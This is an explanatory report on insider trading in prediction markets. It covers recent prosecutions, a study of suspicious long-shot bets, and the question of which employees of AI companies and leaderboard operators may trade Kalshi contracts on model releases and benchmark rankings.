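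His argument about commercial value relies on the 2025 appeals court decision in favor of Nathaniel Chastain. Chastain worked for OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, and bought items before the company featured them on its homepage. The court found too little evidence that the choice of featured items was central to OpenSea's business.

Prosecutors seem to have written the Spagnuolo complaint with that decision in mind. They allege that Google spends heavily on Year in Search each year, that the campaign brings in advertising revenue, and that an early leak would reduce its value. Courts generally accept the alleged facts when they decide a motion to dismiss, so a dispute over the secret's value to Google would normally go to a jury. The argument is therefore more promising at trial than it is now.

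The government has answered the swap argument most fully in the case of Gannon Van Dyke, the soldier who bet on the fall of Nicolás Maduro. Prosecutors called those contracts "inherently economic", according to *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (Tupikova, 2026). That argument will be harder to make about contracts on a list of celebrities. As of early December 2026, the court appears not to have ruled on Spagnuolo's motion.

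### The soldier's trial

Van Dyke's case is further along. Jury selection began in Manhattan on December 7. *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (ABC News, 2026) calls it the first insider trading trial over a prediction market. Van Dyke had tried and failed to have the charges dismissed on the ground that the contracts were not swaps. *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the trial will still have to address that question.

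Van Dyke, an Army special forces master sergeant, helped plan and carry out the raid that removed Maduro in January 2026. Prosecutors say he spent $33,934 on 13 trades between December 27 and January 2 and made a profit of about $409,881. On those figures, he risked about one-eightieth as much money as Spagnuolo and made a third of the profit, because he paid less than 8 cents for each dollar he received, compared with Spagnuolo's 70 cents.

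Prosecutors have more ways to convict the soldier charged over Polymarket bets on the Maduro raid than they have to convict Spagnuolo. ABC Audio's *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid* (2026) reported that they charged him with wire fraud, commodities fraud, stealing government information, and using that information for personal gain. The last two charges would not fit an employee who bets on a private company's secrets. The soldier had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and he has pleaded not guilty.

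His lawyers plan to argue that people did not widely regard such trading by military personnel as illegal or improper. Prosecutors want the judge to limit this argument unless he can show that he knew about other people's bets when he placed his own. A technology worker might try a similar defense, but it would be difficult if their employer had banned such bets in writing.

A conviction of Van Dyke would not settle Spagnuolo's case. A jury might convict Van Dyke on the government information charges alone, and one trial judge's view of what counts as a swap does not bind another. Van Dyke also lived in the United States, so his trial will not address how far the Act applies to traders abroad.

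### What long-shot bets reveal

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) looked for signs of insider trading in all 435,672 markets that Polymarket settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. The Collective, a nonprofit research and advocacy group, defined a long-shot bet as a wallet spending at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less.

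It found 66,425 such bets, and their success rate varied widely by subject:

- 14 percent won across all markets
- 25 percent won in political markets
- 52 percent won in markets on military action and defense

None of these long-shot bets cost more than 35 cents on the dollar, so if prices are accurate, no more than 35 percent should win. In military markets, far more than 35 percent won. The timing was also unusual, because winning long-shot bets outnumbered losing ones in most of the 12 hours before those markets closed.

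The Collective acknowledges that long shots can also do well because the public has misjudged an event, as when traders underestimated Donald Trump's chances in the 2024 election. Many of the bets are also related. Eight wallets made a combined $1.8 million betting on a single American strike on Iran in June 2025. If the market had underestimated the chance of that strike, all those bets would have won together without any leak.

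The Collective also looked at each wallet's record to separate insiders from lucky traders. In markets decided by small groups, such as military commands, 18 percent of long-shot wallets won at least 90 percent of their long-shot bets. The figure was 11 percent in markets such as elections, where insiders have little advantage. Both figures include wallets that made a single lucky bet, so the difference between them is more informative than either one alone.

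In August 2026 the group narrowed its search to wallets that bet on only one or two subjects and won at least 75 percent of their long shots. *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* reports 152 such wallets in military markets, which together won more than $8 million. More than half placed their first long-shot bet within two days of opening an account, much like the wallets that bet on OpenAI's browser. The 152 wallets' average return of 132 percent is weaker evidence because the group selected them for winning.

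The August research also found that high-volume traders and automated accounts watched the public ledger and copied the suspected insiders' bets. A cluster of wallets making the same correct bet may therefore include only one insider, with the rest belonging to traders who copied the first bet.

The Collective's method would miss some of the trading that prosecutors attribute to Spagnuolo. His $381 bet on d4vd was well below the $2,500 minimum, and his average price suggests that he put much of his money on contracts costing more than 35 cents. An employee who knows a launch date could also avoid the filter by placing small bets on unlikely dates or large bets on the favorite.

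The study gives only indirect evidence about technology companies. Culture was the only category in which long shots did better than in politics, so they won less than 25 percent of the time in technology markets. That rate does not suggest widespread insider trading, but the technology category covers much more than AI launches, and a few dozen informed bets could easily go unnoticed in an average.

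## Whether AI company employees may trade on releases and benchmarks

AI company employees generally may not trade Kalshi contracts on their own employer's releases, even if they have only public information. Some of them may trade contracts on leaderboards, because Kalshi names the leaderboard's operator as the source agency for those contracts. Who counts as an insider therefore depends on the details of each contract.

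### A contract on the top model

Under *TOPMODEL*, Kalshi's terms for a benchmark market, a contract pays $1 if a named AI model is first on the LMArena leaderboard at 10:00 a.m. Eastern time on a set date. LMArena shows visitors two anonymous answers to the same question, asks them to vote for the better one and turns the votes into scores. The ranking allows for a margin of error, so several models can share first place. Kalshi breaks ties by highest score, then most votes, then earliest release.

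The source agency is LMSYS, the research group that started the leaderboard. A separate company, LMArena, now runs it, so on a strict reading LMArena's staff might not count as employees of the source agency. They would have trouble using this as a defense, since they can see votes and unreleased models before the public does.

Kalshi has written other benchmark contracts with different triggers. *TOPAI* pays if a company holds sole first place on any day before a deadline. *CODINGMODEL* uses coding scores from another site, LiveBench, and splits the dollar between companies that tie. An insider has the most power over a contract like TOPMODEL, which depends on a single moment. Launching a strong model one day late can change who is first at 10:00 on the date that counts, but under TOPAI a day's delay matters only near the deadline.

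### The Mythos contracts

In 2026 Kalshi listed contracts on when the AI company Anthropic would release a model called Mythos. A release counted only if it was public, "outside of a closed beta", but access could require an expensive subscription. On June 3 the contract for a release before January 1, 2027 stood at 89 percent, according to ClearMarket's *Will Anthropic release Mythos by 2025?* (2026).

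Six days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 only to approved organizations. Fable 5 did not have the name the contract required. Octagon AI showed the price at 28 percent shortly afterward.

Someone at Anthropic who knew the names on June 3 could have bought 1,000 No contracts at about 11 cents each, for $110, and sold them after the launch at about 72 cents each, for $720. But that many contracts may not have been for sale at that price. Trading was thin, and ClearMarket gave a 94 percent chance of a release before November, higher than its figure for a release before January. Those figures are inconsistent, because the January contract also covers the period before November.

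*Anthropic Mythos Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) describes the same thing happening again on September 1. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to subscribers and Mythos 5.1 to vetted organizations, and said they were the same model with different safeguards. Within an hour, the year-end contract traded as high as 39 cents and as low as 13, as some traders bought on the headline and others read the access rules. By then, the contracts for four earlier deadlines had settled No. A release under the Fable name did count for a second set of Kalshi contracts, on the next model in Anthropic's "Mythos tier", and those paid Yes. Struct showed a Polymarket contract on the release of "a Claude Mythos model" by June 9 at 100 percent.

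It is unclear whom Kalshi treats as the source agency for the Mythos contracts. *MODELRELEASE*, Kalshi's standard terms for such markets, names the AI company itself, and the Mythos rules on public access closely resemble those terms. But *When will Anthropic release Mythos?*, from the crypto wallet Solflare, displays the Kalshi rules with the line "Outcome verified from OpenAI", and ClearMarket's record gives OpenAI's home page as the source. Someone probably copied the line from an OpenAI contract. Taken literally, it would bar a receptionist at OpenAI from trading on Mythos, but not one at Anthropic.

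### Who may trade

This table shows how Kalshi's three prohibitions, on private information, source agency employment and influence, apply to six people, assuming the AI company is the source agency for its own release market.

| Person | May trade the top-model contract? | May trade the release contract? |
|---|---|---|
| Employee of the leaderboard operator | No | Only without private knowledge of the model |
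| Engineer who has seen unreleased scores | No | No |
| Manager who sets the release date | No | No |
| Salesperson with only public information | Probably | No |
| Outside tester with early access | No | Doubtful |
| Employee of a rival company | Only without private knowledge of any competing model | Probably, on the same condition |

The engineer and the manager are the easy cases. Unreleased scores help predict which model will lead the ranking, and so do release dates, because a model cannot lead it before its release. Both would also risk a federal misappropriation case if they traded without their employer's permission.

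Leaderboard employees may not trade the top-model contract, regardless of their job. This ban doesn't cover the release contract, because the leaderboard is not that contract's source agency. But AI companies often test unreleased models on LMArena under code names, and an employee who knows which company is behind a code name has useful information about that company's next launch.

An Anthropic salesperson may not trade a release contract that names Anthropic as its source. The top-model contract names LMSYS, so the salesperson can trade it if the other two prohibitions don't apply.

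Employees might be barred from trading even if they have not seen any private information. Kalshi's *Insider Trading Prohibitions*, a page written for customers, extends the insider trading ban to anyone "in a position to access" such information. At a company that posts its launch plans where all staff can read them, this would cover a salesperson who never looked. In the case involving Google search data, Google told Axios that its engineer had used "a tool available to all employees". Under Kalshi's wording, every Google employee with access to that tool would be an insider in a market on the search rankings.

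An outside tester who has used a model before its release knows something valuable about its chances on a leaderboard, but may not know when it will be released. Hundreds of people at approved organizations could use Mythos without learning when, or under what name, Anthropic would sell it to the public. Using the model does not in itself give a tester private information about the release, but an email from Anthropic about its plans would. A tester whose report could delay the launch also has influence over it.

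Employees of rival companies are mostly outsiders in a release market, but they can be insiders in a benchmark market because only one model can win. A Google engineer who knows that Google will release a stronger model tomorrow can bet against today's leader without knowing anything about the company that made it.

### How far "any influence" reaches

Kalshi bars anyone with "any influence, direct or indirect" on the outcome from trading. Any visitor to LMArena can vote, and each vote slightly affects the scores. Read literally, the ban covers everyone who has voted on the site while the contract was open. It would also cover many employees of rival companies, since one company's launch can lead another to release sooner. Octagon AI thought competitive pressure had probably sped up the Mythos-class release.

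Kalshi is unlikely to punish people for a single vote. Its published influence cases concern candidates and a former congressman who had direct control over their own conduct, so they give little guidance on people with a small part in a large decision. A sensible test would be whether the trader could realistically change the result, alone or with others. A group that voted in bulk to push a model into first place could do so, as could an engineer who can hold up a launch by reporting a bug, but a salesperson normally could not. However, Kalshi's rule does not contain this limit.

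Kalshi's *Stopping insider trading* presents the influence ban as one way its standards are "stricter than stock exchanges", which is a fair description of the ban as written. But the ban's limits are unclear, so an employee who wants to be certain of following it has little choice but to stay out of the market or ask Kalshi first.

### What employers forbid

An OpenAI spokesperson said in the report quoted by Slashdot that the company forbids employees to use its confidential information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets". Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* says this bans only trades where inside knowledge gives an unfair advantage. An OpenAI salesperson with no such knowledge could therefore bet on the next GPT model without breaking OpenAI's policy, but could still break Kalshi's rule on source agencies.

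Google told Axios that using confidential information to place bets is "a serious breach of our policies". Like OpenAI's rule, the statement is about confidential information and does not mention a ban on all bets about the company. Ahead of its planned stock market listing, Anthropic was considering requiring ordinary employees to sell shares through plans that fix the trades in advance. Intelligize points out that such plans would not cover an employee's trades in Kalshi contracts on a model release. The usual duty to keep company information confidential would still apply.

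Some companies outside AI go further. The hard drive maker Seagate bans "speculative activities where Seagate is the subject", and the gun maker Smith & Wesson bans any position in an event contract connected to the company. A total ban on bets about one's own company is easier to enforce, because the employer doesn't have to prove what the employee knew. But it might not stop a Google engineer from betting against an OpenAI model because they know Google is about to overtake it. A rule against trading on confidential information would prohibit that bet, so an AI company needs both rules.

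Semafor contacted more than 100 companies, law firms, banks, public relations firms and hedge funds for *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026), published in March, and found that few had rules that mentioned prediction markets. Google had no comment. Semafor did not publish a breakdown of the answers, so the result is a rough guide at best. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* (2026) said that general bans on exploiting confidential information often cover such bets already. An explicit rule mainly stops employees from claiming they didn't realize this.

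Jack Such, who works on business development at Kalshi, told Bloomberg Law that corporate insider trading was "exceedingly rare if it happens at all". The article appeared on May 18, three months after Kalshi announced its penalty for the MrBeast editor and nine days before prosecutors charged the Google engineer over his Polymarket bets.

### The case for letting insiders trade

The economist Robin Hanson, an early advocate of prediction markets, argues that insiders make prices more accurate, which is the purpose of these markets. According to Gizmodo, prediction platforms have used the same argument to attract insiders, calling their bets a "signal". Shayne Coplan has similarly said that an edge is good for the market.

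In the Mythos market, for example, outsiders were paying 89 cents on June 3 for a contract that would be worth about 28 cents within two weeks. If Anthropic employees had sold it heavily, the price would have fallen sooner. Later buyers would have lost less, and people who used the price as a forecast would have had a more accurate one.

But the better forecast would have been available for only six days before Anthropic made the information public. It would also have been about the model's name, while customers wanted to know when they could use the model. They got it on June 9 as Fable, so a price that correctly showed a public release named "Mythos" to be unlikely might have misled them.

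Insiders can also drive people who do research out of the market. *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* contrasts insiders with a French trader who reportedly commissioned private polls before the 2024 US election and earned more than $80 million. His research produced information that would not otherwise have existed. An employee who trades on a launch date spends nothing to learn it and takes profits that might have paid for someone else's research.

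Hari's work on Mythos is a small example of such research. He put the chance of a Mythos-tier release before January at 85 percent and the chance that the public version would carry the name at one in four, so the chance of both was about 21 percent. He called the numbers rough. An analyst who does this research will lose money to anyone at Anthropic who trades after seeing the launch announcement, and may stop doing it.

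### What insiders cost other traders

In 1985, Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published a model of how insiders improve prices and who pays for it. In the model, a dealer offers to buy a contract at one price and sell it at a higher one. On Kalshi, trading firms and ordinary users who leave offers on the order book act as the dealer.

Suppose a contract has an even chance of paying $1, and 10 of every 100 traders are insiders who know the result. The other 90 buy or sell at random, half each way. If the event will happen, the 10 insiders and 45 others buy, making 55 buyers. If it won't, the insiders sell and only the 45 others buy. A dealer who receives an order to buy should therefore think the event has a 55 percent chance:

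55 ÷ (55 + 45) = 0.55

The dealer breaks even by selling at 55 cents. By the same reasoning, an order to sell lowers the chance to 45 percent, so the dealer buys at 45 cents. Each ordinary trader loses 5 cents on average, because the contract is worth 50 cents. Over 100 trades of one contract each, the dealer gains $4.50 from the 90 ordinary traders and loses $4.50 to the 10 insiders, who make 45 cents each. The insiders' profit therefore comes entirely from the ordinary traders.

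Each order also moves the price. After one purchase, the dealer's estimate is 55 percent, and the dealer now buys at about 50 cents and sells at about 60. If the event is going to happen, the estimate will reach 90 percent after roughly 110 trades. With more insiders, the estimate becomes accurate sooner, but ordinary traders lose more. If 30 in every 100 traders are insiders, the estimate reaches 90 percent after only about 13 trades, while the dealer starts by buying at 35 cents and selling at 65, and ordinary traders lose 15 cents each.

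The model assumes that ordinary traders keep trading despite these losses. If half of the 90 ordinary traders leave, the 10 insiders make up 18 percent of those who remain, and the gap between the dealer's prices widens to about 41 and 59 cents. The wider gap gives more people a reason to leave. Eventually the insiders may have nobody left to trade with, and the price would then stop reflecting what they know.

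On the evening of September 1, traders offered to buy the year-end Mythos contract at 15 cents and sell it at 24. If fear of insiders were the only reason for the gap, the model would imply that about 14 percent of traders were insiders. The gap is not evidence that they were, because thin trading alone can produce one this wide. Hari attributes this gap to uncertainty about how Anthropic would name its public model.

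### Whether trust brings volume

Kalshi says that trust is "the foundation of all markets". *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* recounts that Kalshi and Polymarket both mentioned the risk of losing ordinary traders in comment letters to the CFTC. Kalshi argued for attracting people with better research and continuing to prosecute those who misuse private information.

The industry's growth counts against a strong version of this claim, because it suggests that most customers either didn't know about the risk or didn't mind it. Monthly trading rose from $1.2 billion to more than $20 billion in the year to May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law, while suspicions of insider trading were often in the news. Polymarket's contract on a Mythos release by June 9 drew $1.21 million, according to Struct, even though anonymous insiders could use that platform more easily.

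These totals are weak evidence about AI markets, however. Company and financial markets made up only about 1 percent of Kalshi's volume, so traders could abandon all of them without much effect on the total. Volume might also have grown faster with fewer scandals. A proper test would compare trading volume and price accuracy in similar markets before and after Kalshi tightened its screening.

Better evidence comes from markets on economic data. Anthony Diercks, Jared Katz and Jonathan Wright found in 2026 that Kalshi's main forecasts of the US central bank's interest rate were right the day before every decision. Its inflation forecasts were also better than those from more traditional sources. Kalshi bars staff of the agencies that settle its contracts from trading, so markets can evidently be accurate without insiders. Launch dates are harder to forecast, because the public has years of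 economic statistics to study but often only rumors about an unreleased model. Hanson's argument is strongest for markets like these, where outsiders have little information.

### Leaks and launch decisions

Even if an insider's bet made the market price more accurate, it would harm the employer. Competitors who see the odds of a Thursday launch suddenly rise can prepare for it. The employee profits by revealing the company's secret, and the company loses control over when to announce it. Lillian Tsu, a lawyer at Cleary Gottlieb, told Bloomberg Law that companies worry about their reputations as well as their confidential information.

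This objection disappears if the company agrees to the trade, but the bet could still change the launch. TOPMODEL and MODELRELEASE both set a "position accountability level" of $25,000 per contract, the point at which an exchange can ask a trader to explain or reduce a position. At 50 cents each, $25,000 buys 50,000 No contracts. An engineer who held them and delayed a launch past the deadline would make a $25,000 profit. The delay could cost the AI company much more than that, but the engineer wouldn't bear the loss.

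Safety testing makes the conflict more serious. A tester who has bet on the timing of a release can profit by playing down a dangerous flaw to speed it up or exaggerating a minor one to delay it. In the Mythos market, a trader with influence might have won a bet against the release without delaying it, by having the product's name changed before the announcement.

Lower limits on positions would reduce these incentives. The legal scholar Andrew Verstein argued in 2025 that such limits can partly substitute for insider trading law, because they cap what an insider can take from other traders. Limits that are too low also cap the reward for research. This probably matters less for a contract on a product's name than for one on an election, where the public can learn something from a good poll that nobody knew before.
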